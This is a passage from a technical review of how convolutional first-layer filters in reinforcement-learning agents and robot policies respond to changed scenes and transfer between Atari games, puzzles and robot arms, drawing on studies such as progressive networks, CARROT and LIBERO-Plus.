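| Robot | Randomisation | Proprioception | Dim light | Noise | Reflections | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 46.7 | 98.0 | 44.7 | 0.8 |
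| Fetch | No | Yes | 32.5 | 98.8 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 89.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 9.3 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 98.3 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 15.3 |
| Jaco | No | No | 87.4 | 63.5 | 73.4 | 39.4 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 58.7 | 47.8 | 61.8 | 39.9 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 47.3 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 44.2 | 89.6 | 94.6 | 35.6 |

Randomising colours and textures helped the Fetch with dim light and reflections, although neither lighting nor reflections had varied in training. It also helped the Jaco with noise and reflections, but only if the policy had proprioception. It did not help the Jaco with dim light. The Jaco trained with both randomisation and proprioception lost 55 points when the light was dimmed, while the one trained with neither lost 12.

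This may be because the ball always had the same brightness in training. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on red and a bias of −0.6. It outputs 0.4 for a fully lit red pixel and 0 for the same pixel at half brightness. Randomising the surfaces around the ball does not prevent a filter from learning such a threshold.

All eight groups did badly when the camera moved, but the first-layer filters are probably not the cause. They respond to the ball in its new position just as they did in the old one, at least if the shift is a multiple of the stride. Later layers must then convert that position into a movement. If this conversion is still fitted to the old camera position, it may place the ball up to about 20 cm from its true location, twice the distance that counts as success, even when the filters detect the ball perfectly.

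Recent robot policies are also more sensitive to the camera's position than to the background's appearance. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten policies that take both images and written instructions. Changing the camera's viewpoint lowered the average success rate by 62 percentage points, compared with 30 for lighting and 23 for new background textures. Most of the policies are large models trained on demonstrations, so although they behave like the Jaco and Fetch policies, we can infer little about their filters from this.

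Fei and colleagues also found that an extra camera on the robot's wrist can hide a weakness. Under altered lighting, one policy lost 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 without it. A policy may therefore be robust because it has a second view, even if its filters handle the first view poorly.

### Replacing the encoder

Replacing part of the network and repeating the test can help narrow down where a sensitivity arises. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* with Diffusion Policy, a common method for learning robot movements from demonstrations. They replaced the encoder and left the part that generates actions unchanged.

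The new encoder, CARROT, makes eight copies of each image at different brightness levels and processes them all with the same filters. At the end, it keeps the strongest response among the copies at each position. If the whole image becomes darker by one of the built-in steps, and no pixel reaches the limit of the brightness scale, only the order of the copies changes, so the final output stays the same.

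| Test | Ordinary encoder | CARROT |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, normal light | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| LIBERO, image darkened | 44.3% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus lighting changes | 40.9% | 70.2% |
| Real robot, normal light | 87% | 87% |
| Real robot, dimmer light from the side | 23% | 73% |

The real-robot figures come from only 30 attempts each, but the difference between 7 and 22 successes in dim light is large. Only the encoder differed, so most of the ordinary policy's trouble with lighting must have begun there. Training the ordinary encoder on images with randomly varied colours raised its score on darkened images only to 55.1 per cent. But Yang and colleagues changed every layer of the encoder, so their results do not show how much of the problem began in the first layer.

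Blüml and colleagues made a similar comparison with Atari agents. Changing the colours did not affect agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, but it often made agents with the usual convolutional network perform much worse. When the rules of a game changed, however, the object-based agents also performed much worse. Better visual features would therefore prevent only some of these failures.

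### Overfitting to randomised scenes

The Jaco trained with randomisation but without proprioception did much worse in the simulator's plain scene than in its training scenes. This surprised Dai and colleagues, who expected the plain scene to be just one of the many that randomisation can produce. The gap remained when they trained policies with colours and textures that stayed fixed throughout each attempt, so the constant flicker of the surfaces was not the cause.

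A policy trained with randomisation may almost never see anything like the plain scene, even if randomisation can in principle produce it. Random colours and textures usually make the arm stand out from its surroundings, whereas the ordinary Jaco looks uniform. The gap disappeared when the policy also received joint readings, which suggests that it had trouble locating its arm rather than the ball. Its filters may have specialised in the strong contrasts of randomised scenes.

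Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, also found that randomisation can lead to uneven results. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart against randomly coloured backgrounds. Agents trained on half of all possible colours did worse than those trained on an eighth of them, and their scores differed greatly between background colours. Agents trained on a car-racing game with the full range of colours failed to learn.

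Their alternative was to let the agent act only in the ordinary scene and penalise it for representing a recoloured version of the same scene differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left\|f(s)-f(\phi(s))\right\|^2$$

The first term is the usual training objective. In the second, *s* is an image, φ changes its background colour, *f* is the output of the last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Agents trained this way scored consistently well on all the background colours tested in the pole-balancing task. Because the penalty applies only to the last hidden layer, a policy can ignore the background's colour even if every first-layer filter responds to it, as long as later layers remove the difference.

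### How much the first layer's responses overlap

To see how each layer responds to altered scenes, Dai and colleagues measured entanglement. They recorded a layer's outputs under the different test conditions, reduced each set of outputs to a point on a two-dimensional map, and checked whether points from different conditions mixed. The score for *B* points is:

$$S=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\ln\frac{\sum_{a\neq n,\;y_a=y_n}e^{-\|x_n-x_a\|^2/T}}{\sum_{b\neq n}e^{-\|x_n-x_b\|^2/T}}$$

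Here *x* is a point's position on the map, *y* is its test condition, and *T* determines how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of a point's neighbourhood that comes from its own condition, with closer points counting for more. If every point's neighbours all share its condition, the score is 0. If nine equally common conditions mix completely, the share is one ninth and the score is ln 9, or about 2.2.

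| Robot | Proprioception | First layer, without randomisation | First layer, with randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Fetch | Yes | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Jaco | No | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Jaco | Yes | 0.11 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.11 corresponds to a typical share of 90 per cent, and 0.65 to 52 per cent. Randomisation thus made the first layer's responses to different conditions overlap more in all four comparisons. The absolute values are hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues list *T* as 0, but the formula divides by *T*. Scores were generally higher in later layers, so much of the policies' insensitivity to changes in the scene probably develops after the first layer.

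More overlap does not always mean better filters. If every filter in a layer output zero for every image, all the conditions would overlap completely, but the layer would be useless. Overlap is also a poor predictor of a policy's success. In the maps for the Jaco policies with proprioception, scenes with a red cube or a moved camera overlapped with ordinary scenes. Yet the cube reduced the non-randomised policy's success to 26 per cent, and the moved camera reduced both policies' success to 40 per cent or less. A small cube changes only a few of a layer's outputs, but the policy may depend on those outputs to choose its target.

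### Colour, shape and chance

A policy that appears to prefer colour over shape may be responding to just one colour channel. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem, so they seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test. Shrinking the image for the network erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes.

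Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain that yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. An agent that uses only the red channel detects both objects and may choose the line, so it appears to choose by shape.

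If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference predicted the second with an R² of 0.56. That is good evidence for the explanation, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about both colour and shape.

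Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, which the researchers could not explain. Some agents may have learned colour-opponent filters with negative weights on green, perhaps to ignore other things in the maze. The yellow line would then excite those filters less than the red gem would. Inspecting the first-layer weights would test this directly, but the study examined only behaviour.

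Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Dai and colleagues used only five networks per group, so they would probably have missed such a rare case. The single networks in their test with moved distractors could also be unusual.

### Robustness without looking

A policy may also pass a test of colour or texture because its actions hardly depend on the object. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took away a bottle of salad dressing that a robot had to pick up and put a can of soup in its place, and the robot grasped the soup. When they left the space empty, the robot still grasped at the spot where the bottle usually stood. Moving the target also made success rates collapse. Fei and colleagues similarly found that, for five of their ten policies, adding objects made little difference but moving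 the target caused a large drop.

Dai and colleagues' arms could not have succeeded this way, because the ball appeared in a new position for each attempt. A policy that ignored the ball could reach only targets that happened to be near its usual path. Their distractor tests are therefore better evidence about vision than a test in which the target stays in one place.

Policies can also come to depend on things unrelated to the target. When Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved a patch of light in the scene in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, the robot policy OpenVLA became 36 per cent worse at predicting the right action. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces this kind of dependence to training datasets whose parts each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. For example, if all the objects in one part have the same colour,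 a policy can use that colour to identify the task.

Recent policies sometimes confuse two objects for reasons other than colour. *Distracted Robot* (2025) describes a robot in a cluttered scene that picked up a blue, box-shaped can of meat instead of a green, cylindrical can of lemonade. The cans differ in both colour and shape, so neither a simple colour filter nor an outline detector would explain the mistake.

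## Reusing filters in other games and control tasks

The tests in the previous section changed the scene without retraining the policy. A filter that makes one policy reach for a yellow ball by mistake could still be useful to another policy if that policy's later layers combined the filter's output with the outputs of other filters. To test whether filters are useful for a new task, researchers move them into a new network and train the rest of the network on that task.

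### Transplants between agents

Researchers test reuse in agents much as Yosinski and colleagues did in image classifiers. They copy the first *k* layers, freeze or fine-tune them, and compare the new agent with one trained from scratch. Some also run the same-task control, in which the copied layers come from an agent trained on the new task itself. This control matters even more for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's behaviour determines what it sees. If its new layers fit the copied ones badly, an agent may lose every game within seconds and never reach the screens on which its frozen filters would be useful, whereas a classifier would still train on every photograph.

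Most of these studies measure progress by the area under the learning curve, which is proportional to the average score over training. The transfer score is the transplanted agent's area divided by that of an agent trained from scratch. Suppose the agent trained from scratch scores 0 for the first half of training and 100 after that, while the transplanted agent scores 0 for only the first quarter and then 100. Their average scores are 50 and 75, so the transfer score is 150 per cent, although both agents end up equally good. The ratio becomes erratic when the area for the agent trained from scratch is close to zero, as can happen in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

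### Old and new filters side by side

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid choosing between freezing and fine-tuning. They freeze the whole network trained on the first task and place a new, randomly initialised network beside it for the second. Each network is called a column, and every layer of the new column after the first receives the outputs of the layer below from both columns. With one older column, the output *h* of layer *i* in the new column is:

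$$h_i^{\text{new}}=\max\left(0,\; W_i\,h_{i-1}^{\text{new}}+U_i\,h_{i-1}^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here *W* contains the weights within the new column, and *U* contains the weights on the old column's outputs. With several older columns, each adds its own *U* term. In practice, a small extra layer rescales and compresses the old outputs before they enter the new column. Since the first layer of each column receives only the image, the new column always has its own first-layer filters. Its second layer can use these filters, the old column's filters, or both. Later work used the same design to transfer a robot policy from simulation to a physical arm.

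To see which filters a trained network relies on, Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly the action probabilities react to a small change in each filter's output. For filter *m* in column *k*, the Fisher sensitivity *F* and its share of the layer's total are:

$$F_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\hat h_{k,m}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{AFS}_{k,m}=\frac{F_{k,m}}{\sum_{k',m'}F_{k',m'}}$$

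The average runs over the images and actions that occur when the agent plays the new task. The hat on *h* means that the outputs have been normalised, so a filter does not look important merely because its weights are large. (The formula printed in the paper divides by a sum over columns alone. In a network with one column, that would give every filter a share of 1, so the sum presumably runs over filters as well.)

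Squaring exaggerates the differences between filters. If a small change in one filter's output shifts an action's log-probability by twice that amount, and the same change in another filter's output shifts it by half that amount, their sensitivities are 4 and 0.25. The weaker filter's effect on the log-probability is a quarter of the stronger one's, but it accounts for only 6 per cent of their combined sensitivity.

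Rusu and colleagues checked the measure by adding random noise to one layer of one column until the game score fell by half. The less noise this took, the more the agent relied on that layer. In versions of Pong, the measure and the noise test gave very similar results.

### One filter for several versions of Pong

The Pong experiments used versions of the game that were flipped, zoomed, recoloured or overlaid with a fixed noise pattern. In a network trained on ordinary Pong, only one of the eight first-layer filters substantially influenced the policy. The second column that Rusu and colleagues added for the flipped or zoomed game relied on the same filter. This filter's weights did not cancel out over time, so it responded to both still and moving objects. Rusu and colleagues think it was enough to detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position.

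How much else the new column had to learn depended on how the game had changed. After a horizontal flip, it reused both convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the fully connected layer, because the ball and paddle were in different places. In the zoomed game, it reused the old first layer but learned new second-layer filters, which is consistent with the objects having changed size.

Noise was the exception. A column for noisy Pong that followed one trained on plain Pong learned some new first-layer filters, but in the reverse order, the plain Pong column could reuse all of the earlier column's vision. This might be because noise favors filters that average over more pixels. Suppose a white ball covers four pixels. A filter with a weight of 1 on one of them and a filter with a weight of 0.25 on each of the four both output 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in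 each pixel adds an error of about 0.4 to the first filter's output but only 0.2 to the second's. An agent has no reason to prefer the averaging filter in plain Pong, but it does in noisy Pong, and that filter also works without noise.

This is direct evidence that a first-layer filter learned from reward can be reused. However, every version of Pong contains the same few rectangles, so the filter only had to detect small rectangles. The old filter also had an advantage because it already worked while the new ones were still random. Its reuse shows that it was good enough, but a new filter might have been better after training.

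### Unrelated Atari games

Rusu and colleagues also trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added a column for one of 12 other Atari games. A third set of tasks used three-dimensional mazes, where the agent collected items such as apples and avoided items such as lemons. The table gives the transfer scores as percentages.

| Network | Pong versions, mean | Pong versions, median | Atari, mean | Atari, median | Mazes, mean | Mazes, median |
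|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pretrained, only output layer retrained | 35 | 7 | 41 | 21 | 88 | 85 |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 181 | 160 | 133 | 110 | 235 | 112 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 | 131 | 96 | 95 | 185 | 108 |
| New column beside one trained column | 209 | 169 | 132 | 112 | 491 | 115 |
| New column beside two trained columns | 222 | 183 | 140 | 111 | – | – |
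| New column beside three trained columns | – | – | 141 | 116 | – | – |

Each result averages the best three of 25 runs with different settings. The mean of 491 per cent in the mazes must come from a few extreme cases, since the median is only 115 per cent.

In the Pong versions, a frozen column of random weights improved performance by 34 points, compared with 109 for a trained column, so part of the benefit came from having a larger network. In the unrelated Atari games, the random column brought no benefit. The gain there must have come from something the earlier columns had learned, though not necessarily from their first layers.

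The poor results of retraining only the output layer are weak evidence about the filters. Rusu and colleagues attribute the failures in the mazes to low-level visual features, which cannot adapt when the rewarded items change. But the test also froze the fully connected layer, which was the layer that needed relearning in flipped Pong.

Rusu and colleagues' sensitivity analysis of the Atari games is more informative. It covers 72 three-column networks, one for each combination of 12 target games and six ordered pairs of source games. The agents with the worst transfer depended entirely on the old convolutional layers and learned no new visual features, while those with the best transfer combined old features with new ones. They suggest that old features may quickly lead an agent to a mediocre strategy, which it then fails to improve or explore beyond.

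Cause and effect may also run the other way. An agent that makes no progress for some other reason gets little useful error signal, so its new filters stay close to random and it has only the old ones to rely on. The analysis also averages over three convolutional layers, so an agent at the "sweet spot" might have kept all its old first-layer filters and learned new ones only in the second and third layers.

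Agents can benefit from earlier games without sharing any filters. The number of weights in a progressive network grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each new column connects to all the older ones. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) introduced a design that grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. Each new module receives the actions that earlier policies propose, rather than their internal features, and learns its own convolutional encoder when the input is small images. Malagón and colleagues report more transfer than with alternative methods in both Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A good transfer score for a whole network is therefore weak evidence that its filters are general.

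### When layers fail on their own task

Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, applied the transplant method to the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four layers of five-layer Rainbow agents, then either froze or fine-tuned the copied layers. Each game served as both source and target, giving nine pairs and 36 conditions. The 111 runs they report are three per condition plus, presumably, the three original agents.

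| Game to learn | Four frozen layers | Two frozen layers | Copied layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | Own layers no better than scratch, others worse | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |
| Krull | Own layers better than scratch | Layers from Krull and Berzerk better, from River Raid no benefit | All better than scratch |
| River Raid | No agent learned a useful policy | All worse than scratch, own layers worst | None as good as scratch |

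Tyo and Lipton found that transfer between games was asymmetric. For example, two frozen layers from Berzerk helped with Krull, but two from Krull made hardly any difference in Berzerk. When two layers were fine-tuned for Krull, those from Berzerk even did better than Krull's own. This is the study's best sign that early layers are general, although each condition had only three runs.

The River Raid result is the most important one for interpreting other experiments. The new agents reused four frozen layers from a successful River Raid agent, so they had to learn only the output layer, and the original agent's output layer would have worked. They still failed to learn a useful policy. Since the frozen layers contained the information the game requires, the problem must have been in the learning process. One possibility is that the layers were adapted to the screens a skilled player sees,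 while an agent with a random output layer sees mostly the results of bad play.

Failure after freezing does not prove that filters are task-specific. Without Tyo and Lipton's same-task control, the failure of Krull's layers in River Raid would have looked like evidence that the two games need different features.

Fine-tuning can fail even when the task stays the same. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, tested this with four versions of Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. For each version, they took all layers except the output from a trained agent and reused them in a new agent playing that version. Agents with these layers frozen learned almost immediately in all four versions. Fine-tuned agents learned faster at first than agents trained from scratch but ended up worse. In a version with random pixel values around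 the ball and paddle, the fine-tuned agents had a larger area under the learning curve but ended up catching only about 80 per cent of the balls, while agents trained from scratch caught nearly 100 per cent.

The opposite happened in River Raid, where freezing did more harm than fine-tuning. Sabatelli and Geurts believe that the copied layers and the new output layer have to learn in coordination, and that a random output layer disrupts this. If so, a fine-tuned agent may lose useful filters because its output layer sends them misleading error signals early in training.

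They also fine-tuned agents on pairs of different Atari games. With DQV, one of their two algorithms, fine-tuning gave a larger area under the learning curve than training from scratch in only 28 of the 90 pairs. Fishing Derby benefited from every source game, but Pong and Bank Heist never benefited. With the other algorithm, a version of DQN, transfer mostly made little difference.

They suspected that poor transfer was peculiar to this family of algorithms, which learn to predict the return of each action. A more recent study suggests the opposite. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) moved agents between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong after 10 million steps, replacing only the output layers. Over the first 20 million steps on the new game, DQN agents mostly benefited, while agents trained with proximal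 policy optimisation mostly gained nothing or did worse.

Halvagal and colleagues connect this to how the two algorithms group situations. In a maze, DQN represented symmetrically equivalent positions as similar, while proximal policy optimisation did this for positions that required the same action. Symmetry may carry over from one game to another more easily than a set of actions. The researchers describe the link as a correlation and did not test it by changing the representations directly. Still, the two networks had the same convolutional architecture and solved the same maze, so whether layers transfer can depend on the training algorithm as well as on the tasks.

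### The first layer alone

None of these transplants copied only the first layer. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) tested this in *Transfer Learning and Curriculum Learning in Sokoban*, using a puzzle in which a warehouse worker must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Their network had the same filter sizes as the standard Atari network. They trained agents on puzzles with one, two or three boxes, then copied the first one, two or three convolutional layers into a new agent and froze them.

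When filters learned on puzzles with two or three boxes were reused on single-box puzzles, agents with a frozen first layer eventually performed decently but learned less well than agents trained from scratch. Agents with all three convolutional layers frozen levelled off at a low success rate.

In the other direction, layers trained on one-box puzzles helped with two-box and three-box puzzles. Copying two layers worked best, and copying only the first was less effective. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents learn more general features from simpler puzzles.

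The same-task control suggests another explanation. In two-box puzzles, three layers from a one-box agent worked better than three from a two-box agent. If the features were merely task-specific, the two-box agent's layers should have worked better. More likely, the two-box agents had not learned good features in the million steps available, since they solved fewer puzzles and received less reward. Similarly, agents that failed to learn the Atari game Venture had filters that looked more random.

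Yang and colleagues also trained a network to locate the worker in the image, then froze its first layer and reused it in an agent that had to solve puzzles. The agent did much worse than one trained from scratch. This is the clearest case so far of poor performance from reusing a first layer alone.

The game's colours may explain this. The worker is green, the boxes are yellow and the targets are red. A network that only has to find the worker does not need to tell boxes from targets, so its filters may make the two hard to distinguish. But Yang and colleagues did not test a frozen random first layer or return a single layer to its own task, so it is unclear whether the filters had lost information or the later layers had trouble learning from them.

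They also made a version of Sokoban with different textures, but they used it to test the fully connected layers and trained the convolutional layers from scratch. Their experiments therefore do not show whether first-layer filters still work when the same puzzle looks different.

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also moved filters from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, but had more success. They recorded a non-expert playing six Atari games, collecting 10,190 to 21,674 images per game, and trained a network to predict the player's actions. They then copied the first layer, alone or with others, into an agent that learned the same game from reward.

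The benefit of the first layer varied between games:

- In Ms. Pac-Man and Name This Game, every choice of layers beat the baseline. The first layer alone was the worst choice in Ms. Pac-Man and the best in Name This Game.
- In Pong, results improved with each additional layer.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, it made no obvious difference how many layers they copied.
- In Asterix, copying only some of the layers brought no improvement over the baseline.

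The agents in this comparison also scaled rewards differently, and that change alone increased the total reward by 3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man and 7 per cent in Name This Game. If the baseline lacked this change, as its name suggests, part of the filters' apparent benefit comes from the scaling.

The source and target always showed the same game, so the experiment tests whether filters learned by predicting a person's actions are a good starting point for learning from reward, not whether they work in other games. Predicting a player's actions requires information about most of what matters in a game, whereas finding the worker in Sokoban requires information about only one thing. De la Cruz and colleagues may have got better results than Yang and colleagues for this reason, but they also let the copied layers change during training, so any unsuitable filters could improve.

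### How many layers can stay frozen?

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, tested how far into the network they could freeze layers before performance dropped. Their simplest test was MSR Jump, in which a block must jump over an obstacle. They made 140 versions with the obstacle in different positions, trained an agent on half of them, and transferred its encoder to the other half.

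With the whole encoder frozen, the agent learned much worse than it did from scratch, although only the obstacle's position had changed. The best policy is to jump when the block is exactly 14 pixels from the obstacle. A simple linear model could predict the correct action from the frozen features with perfect accuracy, so the features still contained the information the agent needed.

Fine-tuning made the features easier for the agent to learn from. For each image, Arnold and Sha found the five images with the most similar features and checked how many required the same action. The share was 91.4 per cent with frozen features and 98.8 per cent after fine-tuning. When images that require different actions have similar features, small errors in the later layers more often lead to the wrong action. As in River Raid, freezing failed even though the necessary information was available.

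They then examined each layer separately. They recorded 10,000 pairs of images and actions, reduced each layer's output to the 50 directions in which it varied most, and fitted a linear model that predicted the value of each action. If predictions from a layer were equally good before and after fine-tuning, they took this as a sign that the layer could stay frozen.

To check this, they froze the encoder up to a chosen layer and fine-tuned the rest. The results matched the predictions well. In MSR Jump, they could freeze all three convolutional layers without slowing learning, but not the fully connected layer that followed. In another task, a simulated two-legged figure that had learned to walk had to learn to run. There, they could freeze the first two of four convolutional layers, but freezing the third or fourth made learning worse.

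With the two-legged figure, agents learned more slowly when only the first layer was frozen than when the first two were. Arnold and Sha conclude that the second layer already computed useful features. Its weights were also fitted to the first layer's outputs, so early updates from an untrained policy may have disrupted how the two layers worked together. A study that froze only the first layer would have missed this and might have attributed the slower learning to the first layer's filters.

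The control tasks support only a limited version of Arnold and Sha's claim that early layers are "task-agnostic". The walking and running tasks show the same figure against the same background, so a filter for the exact colour of the figure's legs would work equally well for both and would pass every test in the study. The blocks in MSR Jump also look the same in all 140 versions. The experiments show that early layers can stay useful when the reward or layout changes, but not whether they do when the objects look different.

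The prediction test also has limits. A small but important object may cause little variation in a layer's output and disappear when the output is reduced to 50 directions. Early layers may also look the same before and after fine-tuning because the training hardly changed them.

When Chen and colleagues moved their SEER encoder from a standing task to a walking task, again with the same figure, freezing more convolutional layers also saved more computation without lowering performance.

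Arnold and Sha's navigation experiments involve a larger change. They used a convolutional network trained to label ImageNet photographs as the encoder for an agent that had to reach a given point inside a building. The agent moved through three-dimensional scans of real interiors from the Gibson and Matterport3D collections, and also received its position and compass direction. Here, freezing the whole encoder worked better than training one from scratch.

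Fine-tuning the whole encoder did not clearly improve results further. The best learning rate was one millionth, the smallest Arnold and Sha tried, so the encoder barely changed. They suspect that the error signal from reward was too noisy to improve such a large network. When they froze the first eight layers for Gibson, or the first seven for Matterport3D, and fine-tuned the rest, the agents learned faster and reached higher scores than with a frozen or fully fine-tuned encoder. Penalising the policy for acting differently on two distorted copies of the same image improved the results further.

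These results show that early layers trained on photographs can serve a very different goal. But the scans look much like photographs, so the images have similar edges and colours. Training was also short (5 million steps for Gibson and 7 million for Matterport3D), which puts an encoder trained from scratch at a disadvantage. Arnold and Sha also froze at least seven layers together, so the contribution of the first layer is unknown.

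Recent work on much larger models shows the same contrast between early layers and whole encoders. In the 2026 study of compact robot policies, Chen and colleagues found that freezing a pretrained vision transformer lowered success on the LIBERO tasks from 97.0 to 77.2 per cent, about the same rate as training from random weights. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that freezing the early layers of a vision-language model during reinforcement learning improved the results, whereas freezing the late layers removed the gains from training. However, those are transformer layers, not filters applied to an image.

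### What changed between the tasks

The studies seem to disagree about transfer partly because they changed different things. For each study, the table shows the fewest layers it examined, how it treated those layers, and how its tasks differed.

| Study | Fewest layers examined | Copied layers | Difference between tasks | Same-task control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusu and colleagues | One, through its sensitivity | Frozen beside new ones | Appearance or layout of Pong, different Atari games, mazes | No |
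| Tyo and Lipton | Two | Frozen or fine-tuned | Different Atari games | Yes |
| Sabatelli and Geurts | All except the output | Fine-tuned, also frozen in the control | Different Atari games, versions of Catch | In Catch |
| Halvagal and colleagues | All except the output | Fine-tuned | Different Atari games | No |
| Yang and colleagues | One | Frozen | Number of boxes, training goal | Only with three layers |
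| De la Cruz and colleagues | One | Fine-tuned | Training goal | No |
| Arnold and Sha | One | Frozen | Obstacle position, reward, photographs to navigation | No |

The studies that copied only the first layer kept the game or the scene almost the same. Those that moved layers between visually different games copied at least two layers or, like Rusu and colleagues, added new filters beside the old ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have copied the first layer alone between visually different games.

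A direct test would copy only the first layer between games that look different, freeze it, and compare the results with those from a first layer from the same game and a frozen random one. The random control matters because agents were able to learn Pong with untrained filters. The test should also use colour images, since greyscale images rule out colour-opponent filters, which probably depend most on the task.

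## Reusing filters across robots, from simulation to hardware, and from photographs

Dai and colleagues found similar detectors in the networks of two robot arms, the Fetch and the Jaco, but they trained every network separately and did not test whether filters from one robot would work on the other. There appears to be no published test of moving a trained first layer from one robot's policy to another's, though the literature on robot transfer is large and may contain one.

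A fair test would need more than one target. Both arms reached for a red ball, so a filter that detects red would work for either and would seem independent of the robot. If the Jaco had to reach for a green ball instead, the same filter might be useless, but because of the ball's color rather than the change of robot.

### Moving a whole policy to another arm

The closest experiments transfer an entire policy to another robot. In *UniLatent* (2026), policies learned three simulated tasks from 300 demonstrations each on a Franka arm, then controlled an xArm7 or a Sawyer without further training. All three arms have seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and accept the same commands for moving the gripper. Policies that had learned to process images only from the Franka demonstrations succeeded in 80 to 97 per cent of attempts on the Franka, but in at most 5 per cent on the other arms. This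 failure is weak evidence about first-layer filters, because the image encoder was a fully connected network and no part of the policy could adapt to the new arm.

In a second, more useful comparison, the policy received its visual information from a frozen DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on real images. This helped only a little on the new arms. The researchers then trained a copy of DINOv2 on about 110,000 pairs of rendered images, which showed the Franka and a new arm with their grippers in the same position. They trained the copy to match its output for the Franka to the frozen original's output for the new arm. The policy learned from the copy's outputs on the Franka, then used the frozen original on the new arm. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

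| Task | Franka | xArm7, not aligned | xArm7, aligned | Sawyer, not aligned | Sawyer, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box lid | 97 | 40 | 93 | 16 | 81 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 89 | 3 | 65 | 0 | 51 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 93 | 11 | 89 | 1 | 77 |

Images of the new arm passed through the same frozen DINOv2 with or without alignment, so its filters must have kept enough information to control the xArm7 and the Sawyer at the success rates reached with alignment. The unaligned policies failed because they had learned to act on DINOv2's output for images of a Franka, and the output for another arm was too different. A policy can therefore fail completely on a new robot even when its first layer is adequate for both robots. But DINOv2's filters were learned by pretraining on images, not from a robot's reward, so the experiment does not show whether filters learned on one robot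 would suit another.

*Know Thyself* (2021) reports an earlier transfer between real robots, from a WidowX arm with five joints to a Franka. Its system used separate models to predict the robot's movements and the changes in its surroundings, and reused the model of the surroundings on the new arm. This paper also tested the system as a whole, without testing its early layers separately.

### An early policy with borrowed filters

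Levine and colleagues copied the starting weights of their network's first layer from a classifier that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on ImageNet in 2014, although the resulting system is sometimes cited as an example of a robot learning to see and act from end to end. They copied the weights because the next stage of training, in which the network learned to locate an object in the camera image, used only 1,000 images. Training on the robot's task came last and could change all the layers.

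They assumed that filters learned from photographs would suit a robot, and did not compare them with randomly initialized filters. Any edge detectors in this policy's first layer could have come from ImageNet, so finding them would not be evidence that learning to control a robot produces such filters.

The later stages do provide evidence about how well visual layers trained on one task work for another. Levine and colleagues trained two versions of the policy. In one, they froze the three convolutional layers after those layers had learned to locate the object, and trained only the layers that control the arm. In the other, they trained all the layers together. The table shows success rates for object positions used in training.

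| Task | Fixed visual layers | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up a coat hanger | 88.9% | 100% |
| Insert a block into a shape-sorting cube | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 55.6% | 88.9% |

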